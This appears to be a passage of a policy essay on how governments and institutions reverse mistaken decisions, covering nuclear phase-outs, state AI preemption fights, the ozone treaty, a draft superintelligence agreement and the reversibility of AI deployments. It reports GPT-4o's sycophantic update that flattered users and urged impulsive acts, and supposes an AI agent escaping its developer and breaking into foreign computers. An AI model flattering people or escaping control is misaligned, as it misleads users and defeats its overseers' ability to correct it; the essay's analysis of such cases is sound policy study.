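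Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later found the same pattern in budgets. In most years, spending on a given item hardly changes, but very large changes happen far more often than they would if the changes followed a bell curve. The pattern is well established, but it is little help in predicting when a sudden change will come, and it doesn't show which direction the change will take. Attention follows dramatic events, so a single accident may attract more of it than a steady harm that kills more people.

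Even a discredited policy may be hard to end. Eugene Bardach wrote in 1976 that governments seldom end policies because ending them hurts identifiable people, requires officials to admit an error, and earns politicians little credit. He thought a policy was most likely to end after a change of government, in a period of turbulence, or when the government reduced the harm to those who would lose. Peter deLeon (1978) also cited legal obstacles, the expense of starting a replacement, and coalitions of people who depend on the policy.

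Termination is more common than the early writers believed, although early figures seemed to support them. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of 175 American government organisations that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. But he had looked mainly at organisations inside the established departments, which may be the most likely to survive. David Lewis reported in 2002 that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. He also found that political turnover made termination more likely, as Bardach expected.

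### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany has changed its mind about nuclear power several times, which makes it a good test of these ideas.

| Date | Decision | What had changed since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Ban on new reactors, and a working life of about 32 years for existing ones | Social Democrats and Greens had taken office |
| December 2010 | 8 extra years for the seven oldest reactors and 14 for the other ten | Angela Merkel had formed a coalition with the pro-nuclear Free Democrats |
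| Summer 2011 | Permanent closure of eight reactors, and of the other nine by the end of 2022 | The Fukushima accident in March |
| Late 2022 | Extension for the last three reactors until 15 April 2023 | Russia had cut off most of its gas |

Democracies can reverse a policy very quickly under the right conditions, as Germany did with nuclear power in 2011. A 2010 law extending the lives of the country's reactors had been in force for three months when Merkel suspended it. Four days after the earthquake that crippled the Fukushima plant, her government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down while experts reviewed their safety. The lower house voted for the new phase-out on 30 June by 513 to 79. The opposition already wanted to end nuclear power, so once Merkel's own party agreed, no important veto player opposed it. The accident brought the burst of attention that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

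It is less clear what Germany had learned. The official Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power. An ethics commission, whose members included bishops and social scientists as well as engineers, nevertheless recommended closing them within a decade. Merkel, a physicist by training, told parliament that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the remaining risk. She also had political reasons to act, since two weeks after the accident her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost six decades. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could speed up the phase-out even without new findings about the danger of German reactors.

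The court also held that the government owed the operators some compensation, because they had invested money on the basis of the extension and some could no longer produce electricity that the 2002 law had guaranteed them. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, of which the Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.4 billion. The payment also settled Vattenfall's separate claim before an international tribunal.

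The less visible costs were probably much larger. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) report in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that coal-fired power stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimate that the closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to find the phase-out worthwhile.

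That estimate depends on difficult assumptions. An earlier version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent came from extra deaths, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) puts at 1,100 a year. The calculation therefore valued each death at a loss of at least $7.6 million, and a lower value would shrink the total. Even so, the lowest published estimate for a single year exceeds the total compensation the government paid.

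Supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagree about which decision was the mistake. Supporters point to 2011, or to 2023, when Germany closed its last three reactors during an energy crisis. Opponents point to 2010, when the government broke a settlement that the companies had accepted and so became liable for part of their losses. The timing supports their view, because under the 2002 law the last reactor would have closed at about the same time as it did. Jarvis and colleagues measure the cost of giving up working reactors, not the cost of changing course twice. Figures like these also do not settle opponents' older objections about waste and severe accidents.

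There is strong evidence from air pollution that Germany should have closed its coal plants before its nuclear plants, a view that is compatible with opposing nuclear power in the long run. Friedrich Merz, who had criticised the final nuclear closures, became chancellor in May 2025. By then the operators were dismantling the reactors and did not want to restart them, so another vote in parliament would not have brought them back.

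### Belgium's repeal

Belgium's nuclear phase-out shows that a government can reverse a policy in law well before it can do so in practice. A 2003 law banned new reactors and required the existing seven to close after 40 years, by 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep the two newest running until 2035. To persuade Engie, the French company that operated them, the government had to become joint owner of the two reactors and take over responsibility for the country's nuclear waste in exchange for about €15 billion from the company.

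In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two more reactors still closed before the end of that year, because Engie, their operator, had spent years preparing to shut them and did not want to invest in running them for longer. The repeal also legalized new reactors, but building them would take a decade or more. Belgium could have reconsidered the phase-out far more easily in 2015, when all seven reactors still worked and Engie still had plans for them.

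### Reversal under a single ruler

Elections and coalitions produced these swings, which raises the question of whether a government without them would do better. The Guardian's *The trouble with democracy* gives Runciman's term for the idea that it would, "dictator envy". He argues that autocrats get stuck with their mistakes because changing course makes them look weak. Prospect's *Failure is seldom fatal* (2013), a review of his book, objects that autocracies can be just as flexible.

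The Soviet Union's treatment of genetics supports Runciman's argument. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected the existence of genes and claimed that crops could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. He promised quick improvements in harvests, and Stalin liked him. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. The Party's approval settled the scientific question, so institutes dismissed geneticists and schools stopped teaching genetics.

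Lysenko's influence outlasted Stalin, who died in 1953. About 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955, and he lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, but he then won over Nikita Khrushchev. Nuclear physicists, whom the government needed too much to punish, sheltered some geneticists in their institutes. In June 1964 one of those physicists, Andrei Sakharov, spoke against the election of a Lysenko ally to the Academy of Sciences. The members rejected the candidate by secret ballot, which infuriated Khrushchev. Lysenko lost his institute only after Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev from power that October. A commission then exposed the poor results of Lysenko's experimental farm.

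The Soviet state thus officially rejected genetics for 16 years after the 1948 meeting. Historians can't easily say how much this reduced food production, since collectivisation and bad planning also damaged Soviet farming. The case shows that a new leader won't necessarily correct a mistaken policy, because he may listen to the same adviser. It also shows that it helps to have even one institution where people can disagree safely.

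China's recent history suggests that an authoritarian government can reverse a policy quickly, though it does not always do so. In December 2022 the government dropped most of its strict Covid-19 controls within weeks of street protests. A democracy with strong regional governments and courts might have taken longer. But officials had not prepared for the change, and many people over 80 had not had a booster vaccination. Extrapolating from university obituaries and internet searches, Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 1.87 million more people than usual died in the two months after the change. China was slower to end its one-child policy, which lasted from 1980 until the end of 2015, although the birth rate had fallen below replacement level in the early 1990s and Chinese demographers had been asking for a change since at least 2004.

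An autocracy may well act faster once its leader is persuaded. But persuading him can take decades, because those who know about the error have good reason to keep quiet. AI could make this harder if it helps a small group concentrate power.

### American states as trials

A federal country might avoid choosing between one ruler and many vetoes by letting its regions try different rules. The American judge Louis Brandeis made the idea famous in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory for the rest of the country. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, made the same argument about AI in December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

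States sometimes learn from one another. Craig Volden (2006) studied how states ran a children's health insurance programme and found that they tended to copy states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. But Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that politicians have little reason to risk an experiment when other states can wait and copy the result. States may also copy a law because it is popular or convenient, before anyone knows whether it works.

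US states have adopted many AI measures, but these have so far produced little evidence about what works. Tran cites a count showing that by July 2025 all 50 states had introduced AI bills and 38 had adopted about 100 measures. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a frontier AI law modelled partly on California's, which had not yet taken effect. The similarity made things simpler for companies, but New York could not have been learning from California's experience. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026, before the original duties had applied to anyone. Other states could learn from Colorado that such a law is difficult to pass and keep, but not whether it would have prevented discrimination.

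A good trial also needs places that differ, so states can test rules on the use of AI much better than rules on its development. If Illinois restricts the use of AI in hiring and Indiana doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to applicants. A rule about how a company trains its most capable model is harder to test this way, because the company usually sells the same model everywhere. Once California makes the company publish a safety plan, people in Texas can read it too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers can still learn how companies comply with such a law and what the reports contain.

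Tran adds that states define high-risk systems and reportable incidents differently, which makes their experience hard to combine. He suggests a common format for documents and incident reports, so that researchers could compare states while each state kept its own stronger protections.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Technology companies see the variety of state AI laws mainly as an expense. Since 2025 their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to override these laws, a step known as preemption. The first major attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives put in a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1.

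President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order creating a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

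The pressure had some effect even without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's law before the legislature replaced it. In Utah, a House committee approved without dissent Fiefia's bill to make large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House then told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in that chamber by beating a sitting senator of his own party, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

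Congress has meanwhile moved towards narrower proposals. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, and Fiefia later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

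The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

Supporters of uniform rules have a reasonable case. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, points to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. A large company can pay lawyers to work through 50 sets of rules, but a small one may have to stop operating in some states. Uniformity would also help where differences between state laws teach us little about which policies work, since one clear duty to report incidents would produce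 more comparable evidence than several overlapping ones.

CCIA's financial estimate is weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's claim that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumed would follow. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law, so the number introduced exaggerates the burden.

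A mistake in a single national rule also affects every state. If states may not depart from the rule, no one will see the results of an alternative, and correction will depend on Congress acting again. In November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which the federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. States could then add restrictions if the federal rule allowed too much, but they could not loosen it if it forbade too much. Courts would also have to decide which of two different safety laws was more protective.

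In another proposal, the country's governors, from both parties, asked Congress in November to handle risks of national and international scope and to leave states room to govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This division fits the evidence about where state trials are informative, although some problems, such as a chatbot that harms children, involve both how AI is developed and how it is used.

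The November 2026 election gave Democrats control of Congress, but they still cannot pass most laws alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. That would make Republican votes harder to find. Unless the two parties compromise, states will probably keep writing most of the rules.

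### Authority and a practical alternative

In one of Tran's two imaginary hospitals, nobody was obliged to consider a complaint about its AI system. It lacked what Tran calls "authoritative corrigibility", an institution's ability to connect a well-supported objection to a decision that can change what happens. The other hospital had no safe way to work without its AI system, so it lacked "retained option value", the practical room for change that remains after an institution has committed its money and staff. Tran doesn't calculate this value as economists do.

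By 2025 Belgium's parliament had the authority to change nuclear policy but could not make Engie keep the older reactors running. The Soviet geneticists had a sound alternative but no authority to adopt it. An American state that buys an AI system for its welfare offices could easily end up in Belgium's position. It can cancel the contract, but Tran notes that a few large firms supply much of the cloud computing and many of the AI models that public agencies use, and that a customer may lack the expertise to inspect, alter or leave a system. Changing suppliers can mean rewriting software, transferring data and retraining staff while people still need their payments.

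Tran accepts that no institution has the resources to keep an alternative for everything. He also defends some delay. A review that confirms the original decision may still be worthwhile if it gives people good reason for confidence, but one that adds no evidence and leaves nobody responsible only causes delay.

These ideas are plausible, but Tran has not tested them. He based his five proposed conditions on 72 sources he chose for relevance. He says nobody yet knows whether each condition is necessary, whether all five are enough, or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In the countries he compares, he found much more information about resources and formal powers than about particular complaints that led to a change.

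He suggests tracking similar purchases of AI systems over several years, including cases where an agency reviewed a system and kept it. Researchers would decide beforehand what counts as a serious challenge and a workable alternative, and would check whether a budget cut or a supplier's failure better explained the outcome. American states could make this study possible by recording every complaint and reply.

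## International agreements that can be revised

No country's parliament can override another country's laws the way Congress can override a state's, so governments that share a mistaken policy have to agree to change it. A change to a treaty usually binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a faster procedure, which governments have used to turn a modest first agreement into an almost complete ban.

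### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. People thought them harmless until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts CFCs among the hard cases for regulators, because the cause of harm was new and industry already used the chemicals on a large scale. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use, although researchers had not yet settled what caused the hole.

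They also agreed on how to revise that target. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as it now stands, countries can change the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers through an "adjustment":

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed new limit to all member countries at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
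3. The members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The new limit normally takes effect six months after formal notice of the decision. It binds every member, including any that voted against it.

Governments do not have to ratify an adjustment, so no single country can veto stricter limits made this way. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The members have always reached consensus on adjustments, perhaps partly because a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

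The original voting rule favoured the largest users. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption. It also made the cut to 50 per cent automatic unless two-thirds of the members, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Countries that wanted to keep using CFCs therefore could not avoid the cut just by delaying a vote.

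The table shows how the limits on the main CFCs changed. The last column gives the total tonnage a rich country could still use between 1994 and 2003 if it had used 100 tonnes in 1986, leaving aside exemptions.

| Decision | Yearly limit, as a share of 1986 use | Total allowed, 1994–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 635 tonnes |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 245 tonnes |
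| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 50 tonnes |

New evidence prompted these changes. Research flights in 1987 linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine, and scientists then calculated that chlorine would keep building up in the atmosphere even if every country halved its CFC use. The London decision, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), dropped the early cut to 80 per cent but made the later cuts much steeper. It also scheduled a review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". The London timetable required rich countries to end CFC use by 2000, and developing countries had ten more years, until 2010.

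Members can also loosen the rules. They allowed some CFC production after 1996 for uses they considered essential, such as asthma inhalers, until manufacturers had alternatives. They have also had to correct a side effect of the CFC phase-out, because many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, members agreed to an amendment that requires rich countries to cut their HFC use by 85 per cent by 2036. Because the amendment needed ratification, it did not bind the United States until after the Senate approved it in 2022.

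### Tracing the missing CFC-11

Governments report their own production of these chemicals, so a country could break the rules and leave the illegal production out of its figures. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, were rising, although countries had reported almost no production of it since 2010.

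Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions from measurements of the atmosphere, without asking anyone what they produced. Suppose, with rounded figures, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes, people must have released the other 70,000. Some emissions are normal because CFC-11 leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but these leaks should shrink as the old stock runs down. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated that emissions averaged 56,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and 69,000 from 2014 to 2018.

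The first clue to the source was a widening gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres, which pointed to a source in the north. Another was that, at an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia. Researchers then turned to island stations in South Korea and Japan, using weather data to simulate how pollution would have travelled to each one, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* reports that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also found Chinese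 foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11.

China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 less than the year before. The fall came before the pandemic, and Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it. The timing supports their explanation, but inspectors found far too little production to account for the emissions, and nobody has identified where the rest of the increase came from. The illegal production may also have added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to foam and other products, from which it will leak for years.

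*Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from NOAA, the American agency that made the discovery, calls a rise in emissions that began around 2013 the treaty's first known substantive violation. Detecting the rise took about five years, but most of the correction took less than two. Monitoring stations were sparse because scientists had built the network to follow the whole atmosphere and had deliberately put many stations far from industry. The treaty's members have since worked on measuring more regions.

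The treaty's accounts still have gaps. They record the production that factories report, not the emissions that reach the atmosphere, and they leave out CFCs that a factory makes and entirely uses up in producing other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues that scientists need to assess emissions from such permitted sources before they can recognise a violation.

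### Why the ozone treaty worked

People usually give four explanations for the Montreal Protocol's success. A few large companies made most CFCs, substitutes were available, the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and rich countries paid poorer ones to comply.

The small number of producers made the talks easier. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and decided in 1988 to stop. Some substitutes were not ready in 1987. DuPont had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked likely again. A firm deadline therefore helped create the substitutes that made the next deadline possible. The expert panels also included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could tell governments which substitutes worked. Their evidence helped answer the usual objection that a faster phase-out was impractical.

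From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. Non-members were exempt only if they showed that they followed the treaty's limits. The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade restrictions central to the treaty's success because they removed the advantage of staying outside while others paid to protect the ozone layer. A country that left over an unwelcome adjustment would have faced the same bans.

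China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, despite its trade restrictions. In 1990, rich countries agreed in London to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, and China and India joined within two years. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive.

There is only one ozone treaty, so nobody can measure how much each of the four factors contributed. The list also leaves out a condition that all four depended on, which is that the United States had a strong reason to want strict limits. It had the most influence over the talks, and its official estimates in the late 1980s found that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would far exceed the cost even if it acted alone.

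### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its members hold review conferences about every five years. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

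The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three custodians, but secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials raised their suspicions at the first review conference in 1980, but the conference had no way to establish the truth.

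The evidence came from people who left and from outside scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the Sverdlovsk plant. They used the wind to find a source, much as researchers later did with CFC-11. They could do this only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and they were able to visit the city.

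Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets. The objection had some merit, because a small laboratory can serve both medicine and weapons, and a government can empty it before inspectors arrive. But without the system, nobody could check whether countries were complying with the ban.

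Since 2023, a working group has been discussing verification and how to keep up with new science. It hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but had not agreed on a set of measures by then, and in 2026 the convention still has no verification system. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance, but he did not explain how it would work. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. Regular conferences have not made up for the missing evidence about compliance, because delegates can review only what they know about.

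### Assessments and talks on AI

AI already has international scientific assessments. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and the team publishes updates between the annual reports because the evidence changes quickly. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. The panel has since published a brief that covers the misconduct of OpenAI's agents.

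Both AI bodies can tell governments what researchers know, but they avoid prescribing policy. The ozone panels also leave decisions to governments, but those governments share limits that they can tighten at their next meeting. A government that accepts every finding in the AI reports has no international limits to adjust. The AI assessors also lack instruments of their own like those the ozone scientists have.

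After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a way to contact each other about AI incidents. They would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange by November. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two governments may not yet agree on what they are discussing. An earlier attempt at talks led to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 but no regular series.

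A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, for example, the United States could explain early on what had happened. But the channel does not limit what either country may build, and neither government has said publicly what it would have to report.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

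*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the text of a possible treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval, and it would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could go on using existing AI systems. The coalition would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Barnett and Scher, also at the institute, have proposed an "off switch" for AI.

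The ban would start at one hundredth of the computing power that would trigger the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States. By the paper's figures, developers used about four times the ban's threshold for DeepSeek-R1 and about five times for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. The paper argues for low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and it says that a limit set too high would be far more harmful than one set too low.

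The draft allows for revision in several ways:

- The coalition could change the computing limits after the agreement takes effect.
- It could extend the research restrictions to new methods that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.
- An Executive Council would govern the agreement, beginning with the United States and China and adding other powerful states as needed.
- Only a small number of countries would have to agree to a change, so that the coalition could respond quickly.

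An agreement on AI needs this flexibility more than the one on CFCs did. A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whichever year a factory makes it, but AI developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that their methods become twice as efficient every year. After three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would initially have required eight times as much computing power. The coalition would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level to keep the rule equally strict.

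The halt would last until people can build superintelligence safely, and a country would probably gain little by leaving early. According to the paper, the coalition would bring in other countries that might develop advanced AI, using economic sanctions if necessary, or suppress their AI development enough that it poses no threat. A country that withdrew would presumably face the same pressure.

The Council could act quickly, but only if the United States and China agreed. Either could veto a necessary tightening or keep the halt in place after the danger had passed. Other countries would have to follow limits they had little power to change, whereas a majority of the developing countries voting can block an ozone adjustment. Letting more governments decide would be fairer but would slow corrections in a field where a year's delay matters a great deal.

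Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They think the risk of extinction justifies these drawbacks, so someone who thinks that risk is very small would need other reasons to accept a ban this strict.

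### Where the ozone comparison fails

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models or make the chips they need, just as only a few companies made CFCs. This makes an international agreement easier, but the other conditions are much less favourable for AI.

A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a more capable AI system has no obvious substitute, because the capability that customers want also makes it dangerous. Existing models, or systems built for one task such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could replace it for some purposes. The closest equivalent to the new coolants would be equally useful systems that were demonstrably safe, but nobody has yet shown how to build a superintelligence that meets that standard.

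Checking compliance is also harder for AI. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists in Korea and Japan could detect Chinese emissions without anyone's permission. A training run leaves no such trace, so the draft agreement relies on chip tracking, inspections, electricity records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

Military value is probably the greatest difference between CFCs and advanced AI, which is closer in this respect to biological or nuclear weapons. No country expected CFCs to win it a war, so losing access to trade was a serious threat. A government that believes advanced AI could decide a war may accept heavy trade losses to keep developing it, and it will also suspect its rivals of cheating.

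*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, as a possible model. Most also warn against copying it, because software is harder to track than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and private companies do most of the development. There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

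Some works are more hopeful about verification. Baker argues that governments could make it as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and prepared the methods beforehand. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controls on chips do little to contain a model once someone has published its weights.

The Baruch Plan bears more directly on the draft agreement. In this 1946 plan, the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz discusses, argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An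 AI agreement that froze one country's advantage would probably meet the same objection. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this by giving China an equal place on the Council, but the many countries outside it could still object.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is valuable even where the technologies differ, because it gives people concepts for discussing rivalry and helps them learn from failed approaches and imagine ambitious proposals. This is a good reason to study the history, but it does not show that any nuclear institution would work for AI. Nuclear history also gives little reason to wait for a disaster to create agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed despite the shock of Hiroshima.

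A first agreement could be much narrower. In 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to sharing information about the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. It gave them a forum to negotiate limits once the evidence was stronger. The United States and China could similarly commit to using their new channel to tell each other when an AI system escapes its developer's control. They could review the list of reportable incidents every year, after hearing from scientists, and change it without a new treaty. Even this would require some trust. In a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, also in Hatz's review, Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical contact and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A report of an escape would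 be easier to share, although it might also reveal how capable the AI system was.

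## Which steps in AI development can be undone

An AI company can undo some decisions within a day, while others become permanent as soon as it acts, depending largely on who has a copy of the model. A hosted model runs on the company's computers and people use it over the internet, so the company can replace it or switch it off. Once other people have copies, the company cannot stop them from using the model.

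| Decision | What reversal takes |
|---|---|
| Updating a hosted model | The provider restores the earlier version |
| Retiring a hosted model | The provider switches it back on, if it has kept the model and has computers to run it |
| Ordering a company to suspend a model | The government lifts the order |
| Withholding a capability | The company releases it, though others may have matched it by then |
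| Publishing a model's weights | Everyone with a copy would have to delete it |
| Training a dangerous model | The developer would have to delete every copy and prove that none was left |

### A rollback in five days

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the update on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff followed users' reactions over the weekend and by Sunday were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,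 said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had some warning before the launch. A few of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI trusted the trial and launched the update. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials use the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is its testers' impressions.

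The rollback was easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version, needed nobody's permission to restore it, and had given users only a few days to get used to the new one. The rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

### Users who wanted a model back

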